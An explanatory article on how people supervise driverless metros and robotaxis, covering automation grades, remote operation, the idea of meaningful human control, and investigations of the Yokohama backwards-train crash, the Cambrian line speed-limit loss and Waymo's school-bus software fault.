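# Human supervision of driverless transit: software control, remote monitoring and the staff who remain

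## What is a driverless transit system?

A driverless transit system carries passengers in vehicles that nobody on board drives. The main examples are automated metros, which date from the early 1980s. Many airports run smaller automatic trains, known as people movers. In recent years, driverless buses and taxis have also begun to carry passengers on ordinary streets. Staff may still ride along, and some metros put an attendant on every train, but the system counts as driverless as long as none of them drives.

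A metro driver starts and stops the train, watches the track, judges when the doors can close, and is usually the first employee to reach a passenger who falls ill. *Automated metros*, by UITP, the international association of public transport operators and authorities, describes automation as a transfer of responsibility for running trains from the driver to the train control system. Operators can transfer one function at a time, and some functions are easy to overlook. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance on trains without staff from the British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, points out that drivers notice track defects and bad weather and respond to how passengers behave. An operator that removes the driver has to find another way to do these things at least as well.

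### How a train runs without a driver

Engineers divide automatic train control into protection, operation and supervision, as Railway Technical's *Automatic Train Control* explains.

Automatic train protection prevents collisions and speeding by limiting how far each train may travel (its "movement authority") and how fast, and by enforcing both limits. Most automated metros now do this with communications-based train control, which National Academies Press' *CBTC Technology* describes in detail. Each train determines its position and exchanges data with computers beside the line. Those computers track all the trains and set each one's movement authority, while equipment on board calculates a safe speed limit and enforces it.

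Automatic train operation controls the train's acceleration, coasting, braking and station stops. According to EMSD's *What is "Automatic Train Operation" (ATO)?*, a short explainer from the Hong Kong government, the protection system guards the train continuously against excessive speed and collision. Keeping the two systems separate improves safety because the protection system should still enforce the speed limit if the driving software commands too much speed. Many metros with a driver in the cab have both systems. The driver presses a start button, the equipment checks that the train may leave, and the train runs automatically to the next stop.

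Automatic train supervision manages the line as a whole, largely from the control centre. It identifies trains and displays them to staff, sets their routes, adjusts their running to keep to the timetable, and imposes temporary speed restrictions. Engineers class these functions as "non-vital" because the basic safety of train movements does not depend on them. A poor timetable decision can badly disrupt service, but the protection system should still keep the trains apart.

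This equipment does not deal with a person on the track or a coat caught in a door, so designers add platform doors and obstacle detection. Platform doors stand along the platform edge and open in step with the train doors. Under the British guidance, an unattended train cannot leave until every door on both sides is closed and clear and nothing is in the gap between them. If the doors fail to close after a set number of attempts, an alarm sounds in the control centre, and an authorised person must record the cause and confirm that it is safe to continue.

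The alternative is an open platform with sensors that detect intrusions onto the track, but platform doors are far more common. According to UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), 77% of stations on fully automated lines had doors at the end of 2018, as did 87% of the stations built in the previous decade.

Away from the platforms, the Office of Rail and Road expects trains to detect obstacles ahead and brake automatically, but only where safety requires it and so far as is reasonably practicable. The detection range should increase with speed because faster trains need more distance to stop. Trains must also detect their own derailment, brake, and alert the control centre so that other trains can stop. After an obstacle has stopped a train, a competent person must authorise the restart, even if the sensor has cleared.

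### The Grades of Automation

The usual way to describe how much of this a railway has is by Grade of Automation, or GoA, a scale in the international standard IEC 62267. Europe uses the same text as EN 62267. The scale runs from GoA0, where staff drive on sight like a tram driver in a street, to GoA4, in which a train can run with no staff on board. The British regulator reprints the standard's table of functions, which in shortened form looks like this:

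| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (points in system) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
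| Doors, platform gap, safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains into and out of service, supervising their status | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and managing emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control centre staff |

"Staff" here means that staff are responsible for the task, though they may have technical help. The regulator assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff, whereas UITP describes starting and stopping at that grade as automatic. UITP's version fits the grade's name, "semi-automated", and the start-button arrangement described above.

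The first tasks in the table to be automated are setting the train's route, spacing and speed, which a signalling system can calculate. At GoA3, the driver leaves the front of the train and staff no longer watch the track ahead. An attendant may still work the doors at this grade, as on London's Docklands Light Railway.

GoA4 automates the start and end of a train's working day as well as the journey. In *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 包 (2026) list the steps that happen without human intervention: powering up, leaving the depot, running, stopping at stations, returning and shutting down. On Line 5 in Wuhan, the trains also run through the washing plant automatically at night before they shut down.

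The last row differs from the others because the standard allows control-centre staff to do the work even at the highest grade, where the train is "unattended". The row covers diagnosing faults on the train, detecting fire, smoke or derailment, and handling passengers' calls and evacuations. Sensors can report smoke, but somebody may still have to decide whether to hold the train, send it on to the next station or evacuate it. The British guidance therefore expects operators to have rules under which controllers (the people who oversee trains, alarms and passengers) decide what to do about a serious fault. The fuller table is a better guide than UITP's simpler one, which lists operation during disruption as "automatic" at GoA4 and could easily lead readers to conclude that the railway needs no staff when things go wrong.

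A GoA4 label also does not prove that a given train has no staff on board. When Tianjin opened its first GoA4 line in November 2026, Xinhua's *Tianjin Metro Line 8 and its extension line officially start initial operation* (2026) included a photograph of an employee monitoring the train from a driver's cab. The Community of Metros' *Unattended Train Operation* uses the name "Attended GoA4" for lines that could run without staff on board but carry them on every train, for instance to help passengers.

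### Four decades of automated metros

Railway Technology dates the first driverless metro to 1981, in Kobe, Japan. Lille, France, opened its automated metro in 1983. The Docklands Light Railway followed in 1987, before anyone had defined the grades of automation (GoA). Its designers planned for driverless trains from the start, and the Office of Rail and Road classes it as nominally GoA3 but technically capable of GoA4.

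The early automated lines mostly used small trains. By the end of 2018, medium and large trains accounted for three quarters of the automated network, and two cities had converted older lines to driverless operation. Nuremberg completed its conversion in 2009, and Paris converted Line 1 in 2012. Converting a line is harder than building a new automated one because engineers have to install and test the equipment while the old service keeps running. In its 2018 report, UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7% of the growth over the following decade. Glasgow's small Victorian Subway has since acquired new trains, signalling, platform barriers and a control centre in an upgrade that aims to make unattended running possible.

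The world took 37 years, until March 2018, to reach its first 1,000 km of fully automated metro. At the end of that year there were 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities, totalling 1,026 km. UITP expected that length to triple by 2023, but it fell short. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), the most recent worldwide count, lists 2,279 km of GoA4 metro in 60 cities at the end of 2023. That was 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its 831 lines, or about 116 lines. The count covers only trains with at least two cars and capacity for at least 100 passengers, so it excludes many small people movers.

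This total is now well out of date, mostly because of China. CAMET's *2026 年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), from the country's urban rail association, gives 1,925 km of GoA4 line in mainland China at the end of June 2026, up from the 891 km CAMET gave for the end of 2023. Adding that growth of over 1,000 km to UITP's total gives roughly 3,300 km worldwide, even if no other country had built anything. The sum is approximate, since CAMET counts some kinds of urban railway that UITP leaves out, but it is probably too low. Riyadh has opened six automated lines since UITP's cut-off date. In Sydney, driverless trains now run 66 km from Tallawong to Bankstown, after the last section opened in October 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026).

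### Driverless buses and taxis

Road vehicles have their own scale, whose numbers do not match the railway grades. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard also known as J3016, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels concern the "dynamic driving task", the moment-to-moment work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, do all of this while they are engaged.

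At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system drives and handles failures without needing anyone to take over, but only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain. The domain might be a mapped city centre in fair weather or, in one of the standard's examples, a single military base in daylight at no more than 25 miles per hour. Level 5 has no such limits. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), Level 4 taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, while Level 5 is not expected in the foreseeable future.

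GoA4, the railway grade, covers doors, depots and emergencies as well as driving, whereas Level 4, the road level, covers only driving. SAE International classes sending out vehicles, answering passengers and handling breakdowns as "fleet operations", so a taxi can be fully Level 4 and still depend on a company's staff for everything except driving.

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip, it must bring itself to a **minimal risk condition**, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It might return to base, park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on or, at worst, stop in its lane. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) warn in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that stopping does not guarantee an acceptable level of risk. A car that brakes hard in moving traffic may be hit from behind.

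Often the vehicle is working properly but has met a situation it cannot resolve. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* that researchers and practitioners do not expect current systems to handle every situation a human driver can. With no driver on board, a person has to step in remotely, and there are two main ways to do it.

In **remote assistance**, a person at a distance gives information or advice while the automated system continues to do all the driving. If a taxi stops for an object in its lane, for example, an assistant can look through its cameras, recognise an empty bag and tell the system to proceed. Drawing a new path around roadworks also counts as assistance, because the vehicle still does the steering and braking.

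In **remote driving**, a person in another location steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the automated system. SAE International does not count this as driving automation, because that person is the vehicle's driver.

Some actions don't fit either definition well, such as ordering a vehicle to make a safe stop, releasing it to start again or sounding its horn. Shi and colleagues report a proposal to call these "remote intervention". The word "teleoperation" is best treated with caution, because some writers use it only for remote driving and others use it for the whole range of remote actions.

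The definitions also leave a practical problem unsolved. Suppose a taxi reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, a remote operator guides it in, and the connection fails halfway through. The taxi's own emergency manoeuvre may not work there, because its designers did not intend it for those conditions. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle could still come to an adequate stop on its own.

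### Closed track and open street

Driverless metros and driverless road vehicles differ physically mainly in what can get in their way. UITP defines a metro as running on an exclusive right-of-way, which no other traffic crosses. The same system normally controls every train on the line, and tunnels, viaducts, fences and platform doors keep many obstacles off the track. Driverless taxis and buses don't have this protection. The roads in SAE International's standard are public and serve everyone, including cyclists, pedestrians and people driving ordinary cars, and the vehicle has to recognise and respond to all of them as it travels.

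The long record of automated metros is therefore weak evidence of how well a car can drive itself through traffic, but much better evidence of the work that remains for people once a machine does the driving. Under British rules, if staff know that someone is on the track, trains may not continue there in unattended mode. A taxi could barely operate under the same rule, because people are so often on city streets.

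## In what sense do people still control it?

A metro driver approaching a sharp curve checks the speed and brakes. On a driverless line, software slows every train there to a limit that an engineer chose, perhaps years earlier. The driver has **operational control**, which means deciding a vehicle's movements as they happen, such as when to start, how hard to brake and whether to open the doors. The engineer has **programmatic control**, deciding the vehicle's behaviour in advance through design, software, settings, timetables and rules.

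On metros, it is fairly accurate to say that automation has only moved people from operational to programmatic control, so that somebody is always in charge. But this holds only under conditions that an operator can fail to meet. The claim also deserves close examination because it suits the companies that build and run driverless systems.

### Who decides what, and when

People and computers make the decisions behind a single metro trip on very different timescales. The intervals below are rough, and operators divide the work differently.

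| Timescale | Decision | Who makes it on an automated metro |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Design: track layout, platform doors, braking rates, what a train does when a sensor fails | The transport authority, the operator's engineers and the suppliers, subject to safety regulators |
| Weeks or months | Software release: corrected faults, new track data, new functions | The supplier's engineers write and test it, and the operator accepts it |
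| A day | Timetable: first and last trains, intervals between trains | The operator's planners |
| Minutes | Regulation of the service: holding a train, changing the order of trains, turning one back early | Supervision software, which controllers can overrule |
| Seconds | Braking, accelerating, keeping below the speed limit | Computers on the train and beside the line |

People make most of the slow decisions, while computers make most of the fast ones. *Automation of the rail* (Stene, 2018) describes two control loops that make the fast decisions. The inner loop drives the train according to the plan. The outer loop monitors traffic, detects delays and conflicts, works out a new schedule and sends it to the trains.

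Computers can take over decisions from people. Planners otherwise set the frequency of trains in the timetable, but Stene mentions a system for the Copenhagen metro that would adjust it automatically to the number of passengers. Computers can also take over work from other computers. *Who drives the driverless train?*, a page by the French train manufacturer Alstom, describes a newer design in which the control centre gives each train its destination and the train's own computer sets the points along the way. Older designs leave the points to the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, but in both designs people decide where the trains should go.

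People also keep some operational control, for instance when a controller holds a train at a platform or someone authorises a restart after an obstacle has stopped a train.

The operator of a driverless taxi decides which streets it may use, at what hours and in what weather. Dispatching software matches cars to passengers minute by minute instead of following a timetable, and the driving system makes the decisions needed within seconds.

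### A new speed limit on a curve

Suppose an inspection finds unusual wear on the rails of a curve with a radius of 300 metres, where metro trains run at 70 km/h. A train's sideways acceleration on the curve is the square of its speed divided by the radius. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, that is about 1.26 m/s². At 50 km/h it is 0.64 m/s², roughly half. The track engineer decides that trains should take the curve at 50 km/h.

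Staff can impose a speed limit most quickly by entering a temporary restriction through the supervision system. To make a limit permanent, engineers have to change the track data that the train control computers use, then test and install the new version.

Computers do the rest. The onboard computer works out the train's position and calculates back from the start of the curve to find the latest point where the train can begin to brake. At a braking rate of 0.8 m/s², slowing from 70 to 50 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 116 metres, so the driving software starts braking at least that far before the curve and holds the lower speed until the last car has left it. The protection system enforces the same limit separately.

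If the curve is 200 metres long and the train 100 metres, the new limit also adds about eight seconds to each trip, and the planners may have to allow for that in the timetable. Maintenance staff later measure the rails again, and the engineer can then keep the limit, lower it further, or have the rails replaced and remove it.

An engineer who sets the speed limit for a curve in the software decides how fast every train goes there. Nobody makes a further decision when a particular train reaches the curve. A mistake in the limit would also affect every train. If the trains had drivers, the engineer would have to put up a sign, issue a notice and rely on each driver to obey the limit.

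Stene recounts a 2013 accident in Spain in which a high-speed train entered a curve at 180 km/h, where the limit was 80, and derailed, killing 79 people. The driver was on the phone to staff at the train company. The train's European protection equipment had been out of use since 2012 because of reported operating problems. Its coverage ended 4 km before the curve. If it had been working, it would have shown the driver a message at that point and applied the brakes unless the driver acknowledged the message within five seconds. The driver could still have tapped the screen, returned to the phone and taken the curve too fast.

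The Spanish crash involved a failure of programmatic control as well as a driver's error. The decision to run the train without its protection equipment removed a safeguard from all its future trips.

### A slower control loop

Engineers call a control system closed-loop when the results of one action influence the next, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heating. A timer that switches off an oven after an hour, whether or not the food is cooked, is open-loop.

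The argument for programmatic control is that the engineer closes a loop too:

1. People write the rules that determine how trains behave.
2. People find out how trains behave under those rules.
3. People can revise the rules if the results are bad.
4. Whoever sets the behaviour of a process, observes the results and corrects it controls that process.
5. So people control driverless trains, through a loop that takes days, months or years where a driver's takes seconds.

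The fourth step draws on an established engineering idea called **supervisory control**. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes it as an arrangement in which a computer runs the fast control loop through its own sensors and machinery, while a person sets the starting conditions, receives information and makes occasional adjustments. The name comes from a comparison with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the supervisor receives a summary of the results. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

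Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a cycle of five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost immediately while monitoring, gives new instructions some time after an intervention, and takes longest to apply what was learned to the next plan. Metro controllers do much of the monitoring and intervening, while the speed limit on the curve is set through the slower process of learning and planning.

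Programmatic control is in effect the slow part of supervisory control, made more fragile by being spread across several organisations. The planner, the software supplier, the controller and the maintenance crew are different people, often with different employers, and feedback works only if what one of them learns reaches another who can act on it.

Drivers used to supply much of the information people had about how trains behave. Jesse Dunietz reported in Undark in 2018 that New York train crews often call in about an unusual sparkle or strange movement on the line. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) adds that a driver may hear a rail breaking. An operator without drivers needs another source, such as maintenance trains that inspect the rails with ultrasound, so that the people who write the rules can learn how well they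 work.

In a 2015 talk about his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, David Mindell, an engineer and historian at MIT, called full autonomy a myth. He argued that engineers have repeatedly planned to automate people out of a machine, only for its users to put them back. The Apollo engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to go home, but the astronauts ended up with many instruments and controls. Mindell said that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" around it. He described programming as placing human intentions in software that runs later, which is very close to programmatic control.

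Mindell also predicted from this history that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind, according to MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015). Driverless taxis now run commercially, so the history of submersibles and spacecraft was a poor guide to how far companies could automate driving. It was more useful for predicting what work would remain, since the taxis still need people to set their limits and help them when they get stuck.

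Ashley Nunes, then a research scientist at MIT, made a stronger claim in Dunietz's article, saying that Nunes and colleagues had looked for a safety-critical system with no human oversight and could not find one. Dunietz added "real-time" to the quotation in brackets, so the remark concerns people who watch a system while it runs. An unsuccessful search proves little, and an implanted defibrillator, which delivers a shock with nobody watching, looks like a counterexample. The remark does fit automated metros, which have controllers on duty. It does not support the idea that programmatic control is enough, and if anything it counts against it, because operators who trusted their rules completely would not need anyone to watch.

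### Four objections

Programmatic control can address kinds of event, such as falls from platforms, but it cannot respond to a single fall, because revising the software takes weeks and an accident takes seconds. The people who decided years ago to install platform doors made every such fall less likely, and those who specified the obstacle sensors and brakes largely determined what happens if someone reaches the track anyway. A driver might also be too late to prevent an accident, since trains need a long distance to stop.

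That reply covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. After an unforeseen accident, a new rule can protect later passengers but not the first victims. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that people are more likely to lose control when their orders pass through more levels and take longer to have an effect, unless those lower down can interpret the orders to suit local conditions. A driver can do that, but software can do it only to the extent that its designers have provided for it.

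Even a known danger may take longer to deal with in software. Haxthausen and colleagues point out that managers can warn drivers about a new hazard, and the drivers can act on the warning quickly. An image-recognition system may need new training data, tests, certification and an update. Until the update is ready, operators can reduce the risk with crude measures that need no new software, such as slowing the trains or closing the line. They also need somebody who can act during an incident, so programmatic control cannot entirely replace operational control.

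Another objection is that if every machine counts as human-controlled, calling a metro "human-controlled" does not distinguish it from other machines. Mindell used to say that only a rock is truly autonomous, until geologists pointed out that its environment shapes even a rock. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, find a similar problem in a well-known model by the psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control. On a generous reading of the model, a person who only chooses the destination controls the car. They object that such a person may be holding "very loose reins", with little understanding of how the car carries out the plan.

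Saying that people still control a driverless metro is informative only if some systems are not under human control. A landmine, for example, works as its designers intended, but nobody observes or corrects it once the soldiers who laid it have gone. A metro operator that kept no record of faults, or had no means of changing the software, would have similarly little control over its trains. The degree of control depends on how soon people learn of a problem, how well they can predict the effect of a change, and how quickly they can make it.

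The people who wrote the rules may also be gone, since a metro can outlast the careers of its first software engineers and sometimes the company that employed them. The argument above fails if nobody is left to revise the rules. The present ability to understand and change the rules therefore matters more than who wrote them. A city keeps control of its traffic laws after the politicians who passed them retire, because their successors can read and amend those laws.

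A metro operator may be worse placed than those successors because it may lack the source code, or staff who understand it. Stene notes that communications-based train control, the usual system on automated metros, is specific to each supplier, whereas the European main-line system follows a common standard. Another company therefore cannot easily take over the work. An operator abandoned by its supplier could still change the timetable, impose temporary speed restrictions or stop the service, but it could not correct a fault in how the software calculates a braking curve. How much control it keeps depends largely on whether it obtained the documentation, test equipment and training while the supplier was still there.

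The hardest objection concerns software that nobody writes rule by rule. In **rule-based** software, engineers write the instructions, for example that the brakes must apply if the train exceeds its speed limit. They can look up the rule to find out why a train braked, and rewrite it to change how the train behaves. In **learned** software, engineers choose a type of model, a large collection of examples and a measure of success. A training process then adjusts many numbers in the model until its outputs score well. Because it is impractical to write rules for everything a pedestrian might look like, driverless road vehicles recognise their surroundings with learned software, in which no line of the finished program states what a pedestrian is.

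Learned software can give correct results for the wrong reason. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program was responding to the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. In traffic, a fault of this kind might stay hidden until a car met a pedestrian in an unusual setting.

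People still choose the training examples for learned software, design its tests, limit where the vehicle may go and withdraw a version that performs badly. They can also surround the learned part with written rules. Haxthausen and colleagues recommend strictly separating the two in autonomous trains. In their design, fixed rules govern when a train switches between normal, degraded, remote and manual operation. They reported in 2022 that the railway standards prohibited artificial intelligence in functions above SIL-1, the lowest of four safety integrity levels, while train protection and interlocking require SIL-4, the highest. Under those standards, the software that enforces the speed limit on the curve must be rule-based.

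Separate modules help in cars as well. *CARE Drive A Framework for Evaluating Reason-Responsiveness of Vision Language Models* (2026) cites work in which engineers state explicitly whose reasons matter and the system selects the path that best fits those reasons, so its decisions can be traced to what people intended. Where one learned model handles most of the driving, engineers have to infer its rules from tests. After retraining it to correct one fault, they must check that they have not introduced another. They may be able to measure how often it behaves as intended without being able to say why, so they have weaker control over it than the track engineer has over the curve.

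### When is the control meaningful?

The term **meaningful human control** comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but had no detailed account of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and extended them to self-driving cars.

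**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Part of the test is whether the system would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. On the curve, the engineer's reason for the speed limit is to limit the force on worn rails. A train responds to that reason if it slows in the right place, but not if it miscalculates its position and slows after the curve, even if its software contains the correct limit.

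The reasons may be those of designers, programmers or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the person in control to be close to the event in time or space, so a decision made years earlier can count. They also do not rule out machine learning, though they accept that people may have to set a threshold for how reliably a system must respond.

Some reasons are harder to build into an automated system than others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes immediate reasons, such as yielding to a pedestrian, from broader reasons that shape the whole trip, such as getting home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to the immediate reasons and still fail on the broader ones. The same could happen on a metro. Stopping a train when a sensor detects a fault is usually sensible, but smoke in a tunnel may be a reason to continue to the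 next station, in which case stopping would follow the rule but defeat its purpose.

Engineers can also satisfy the tracking condition by changing the vehicle's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful control if it ran in a lane separate from them. Metro builders keep people off the track in the same way, so a metro can meet the condition with simpler software than a driverless taxi needs.

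**Tracing** requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails, even though nobody intends any misuse, because no single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

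A metro could have the same gap. Suppose that the supplier's engineers know that an obstacle sensor often misses small objects, while the operator's safety manager, who is responsible for the service, believes that it detects everything. The manager needs the engineers' knowledge and enough time and staff to use it, not a more senior title. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, lists training, staffing and work processes among the things that such control depends on. Legal responsibility is a separate matter, because a company can be liable even if nobody there understands the software.

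A system can meet both conditions without being safe or good. An operator that knowingly set a dangerous speed limit to save a few seconds would have meaningful control of its trains, which is why people could blame it for the result.

Programmatic control of the trains on the curve counts as human control if the trains reliably slow where the worn rails require it, and if someone who understands both the speed limit and the software can change them and expects to answer for the outcome. That person must also be told about the condition of the rails. If nobody measures the rails again, or if only a supplier that no longer exists could alter the software, the limit remains in force but people have largely lost control of it.

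## What happens when the error is in the software or design?

When people control vehicles through rules written in advance, a mistake can go unnoticed for years before it hurts anyone. Such mistakes affected a driverless train in Yokohama that ran backwards and a Welsh railway whose signalling lost its temporary speed limits. A software release for driverless taxis caused trouble much sooner, when cars began to drive past stopped school buses. Independent investigators have explained both railway cases thoroughly, but the fullest account so far of what caused the taxi problem comes from the taxi company.

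### Yokohama: a train that ran backwards

The Kanazawa Seaside Line has run trains without crews since 1994. On 1 June 2019, a five-car train left the Shin-Sugita terminus on time at 20:15, but in the wrong direction. It reached 25 km/h and hit the buffer stop about 25 metres away. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), the collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 seriously.

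Two wires gave the motors their direction, one live on outbound trips and the other on inbound trips. A separate wire carried the command to apply power. The motor controllers stored the last direction they had received and kept using it if both direction wires were dead. The outbound wire had probably rested against a steel edge in an equipment compartment since the train was built. Vibration wore through the insulation, and the wire broke during the 19:15 trip.

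| Departure | Direction ordered | Outbound wire | Stored direction the motors could fall back on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15 from Shin-Sugita | Outbound | Breaks on the way | Outbound | Train continues normally |
| 19:43 from the other terminus | Inbound | Broken, but not needed | Not needed, as the inbound wire works | Train runs normally |
| 20:15 from Shin-Sugita | Outbound | Broken | Inbound, from the previous trip | Train runs backwards |

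Before each departure, the train sent its direction to a computer at the station, which compared it with the direction ordered. But the signal came from the wires that selected the driving desk, not from those that fed the motors. The desk wires were intact, so the station computer received "outbound" and let the train go. The designers had first planned to report the state of the motor wires, but changed this in a design review because the signals would have disagreed whenever a train crept backwards to correct its position at a platform.

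The train also had a detector for backward movement, but it needed a live direction wire to work. The overrun protection at the end of the track relied on an antenna at the far end of the train, which reached the protected section only after the impact. Controllers had no alarm before departure, and the run lasted eight seconds. The Japan Transport Safety Board would expect the crew of a staffed train to notice the movement and brake, but on an unattended train the equipment has to do both.

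The operator had never replaced its fleet before, and the manufacturer had never designed a train of this kind. The operator thought the manufacturer was responsible for the entire design, while the manufacturer thought its suppliers were responsible for the safety of their own devices. They held 32 design review meetings without studying what would happen if a direction wire failed.

After the accident, the operator had the motor software changed so that the motors draw power only when exactly one of the two direction wires is live. The train now reports the state of those wires to the station, and brakes if it moves while both are dead. The operator also checked the wiring on every train of that type and added protection where it ran close to metal.

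### Wales: speed limits that disappeared

The trains on the Cambrian lines had drivers, but the case is still relevant because a computer supplied their speed limits, as on a driverless metro, and there were no trackside signs for temporary limits. Since 2011, the lines have used a pilot installation of the European main-line train control system. Its central computer, the radio block centre, sends each train its movement authority and speed limits, which a cab screen displays and on-board equipment enforces.

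*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the failure to an automatic restart of the radio block centre on the evening of 19 October 2017. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, and each one cleared the temporary speed limits but kept the permanent ones. A second computer, called GEST, stored copies of the temporary limits and should have sent them back, but part of its program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, so it sent nothing.

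A human check should have caught this. After every restart, signallers compared the limits on a screen with a printed list before letting trains move again. But the part of the program that had stopped also updated the screen. The screen still showed all seven limits in green, as it had before the restart, so the signallers had no reason to keep the line closed.

Three trains ran the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit set to give people at a level crossing time to see a train coming. Its driver then reported a fault with the cab display. Nobody was hurt. Drivers also received weekly notices of temporary limits, a source of information that did not depend on the computers.

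The signallers' check was useful only if the screen got its information by a separate route. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the check but never wrote that condition into the requirements. Its engineers in France prepared the software specification, and colleagues in Spain wrote the program, probably without knowing that the routes had to be separate.

At first, staff re-entered every limit by hand after a restart and ran a test train to confirm them. Later they used a data logger to verify the upload, and maintenance staff checked the transmissions daily. RAIB also recommended that the supplier find a technical solution that did not depend on such procedures. More than six years after the incident, a letter from the rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), recorded that recommendation as closed.

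### Waymo: a fix that did not end the problem

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, updates the software on its own cars. It described the school bus fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, the signals that require traffic to wait while children get on or off.

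Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, then filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car already had the new software by then, so the word "recall" is a little misleading. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

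School officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three more incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025). The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes another on 12 January 2026, in which the car stopped correctly but drove on after a remote agent wrongly answered that the bus had no active signals. Some of the later incidents may therefore have had causes other than the original fault.

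In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to establish whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after Waymo finished the update. The update therefore had not solved the whole problem, though incidents did not necessarily become more frequent, since the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

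Waymo could also have reduced the risk without new software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars obeyed the law. Waymo refused, according to the safety engineer Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo's safety chief told Axios that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both claims could be true, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still be worse in one situation.

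### One error, many vehicles

Each of these errors affected many vehicles, as a wrong speed limit on a curve would. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect. In Yokohama, every train of the type had the same dangerous circuit, although only one had a broken wire. On the Cambrian lines, every train lost the temporary speed limits when one program stopped. Central control of software also makes mistakes quicker to correct. Waymo, for example, updated its fleet in 12 days.

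Monitoring did not prevent the railway failures because the monitors depended on the faulty systems for their information. The station computer in Yokohama and the signallers in Wales both made the right comparison but with wrong data, so watching the screen more carefully would hardly have helped. The warnings came from a passenger in Yokohama who used the intercom and a driver in Wales who questioned the cab display. In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded passing cars. Waymo's own monitoring did better than the railways' and found the first known incident without a citation.

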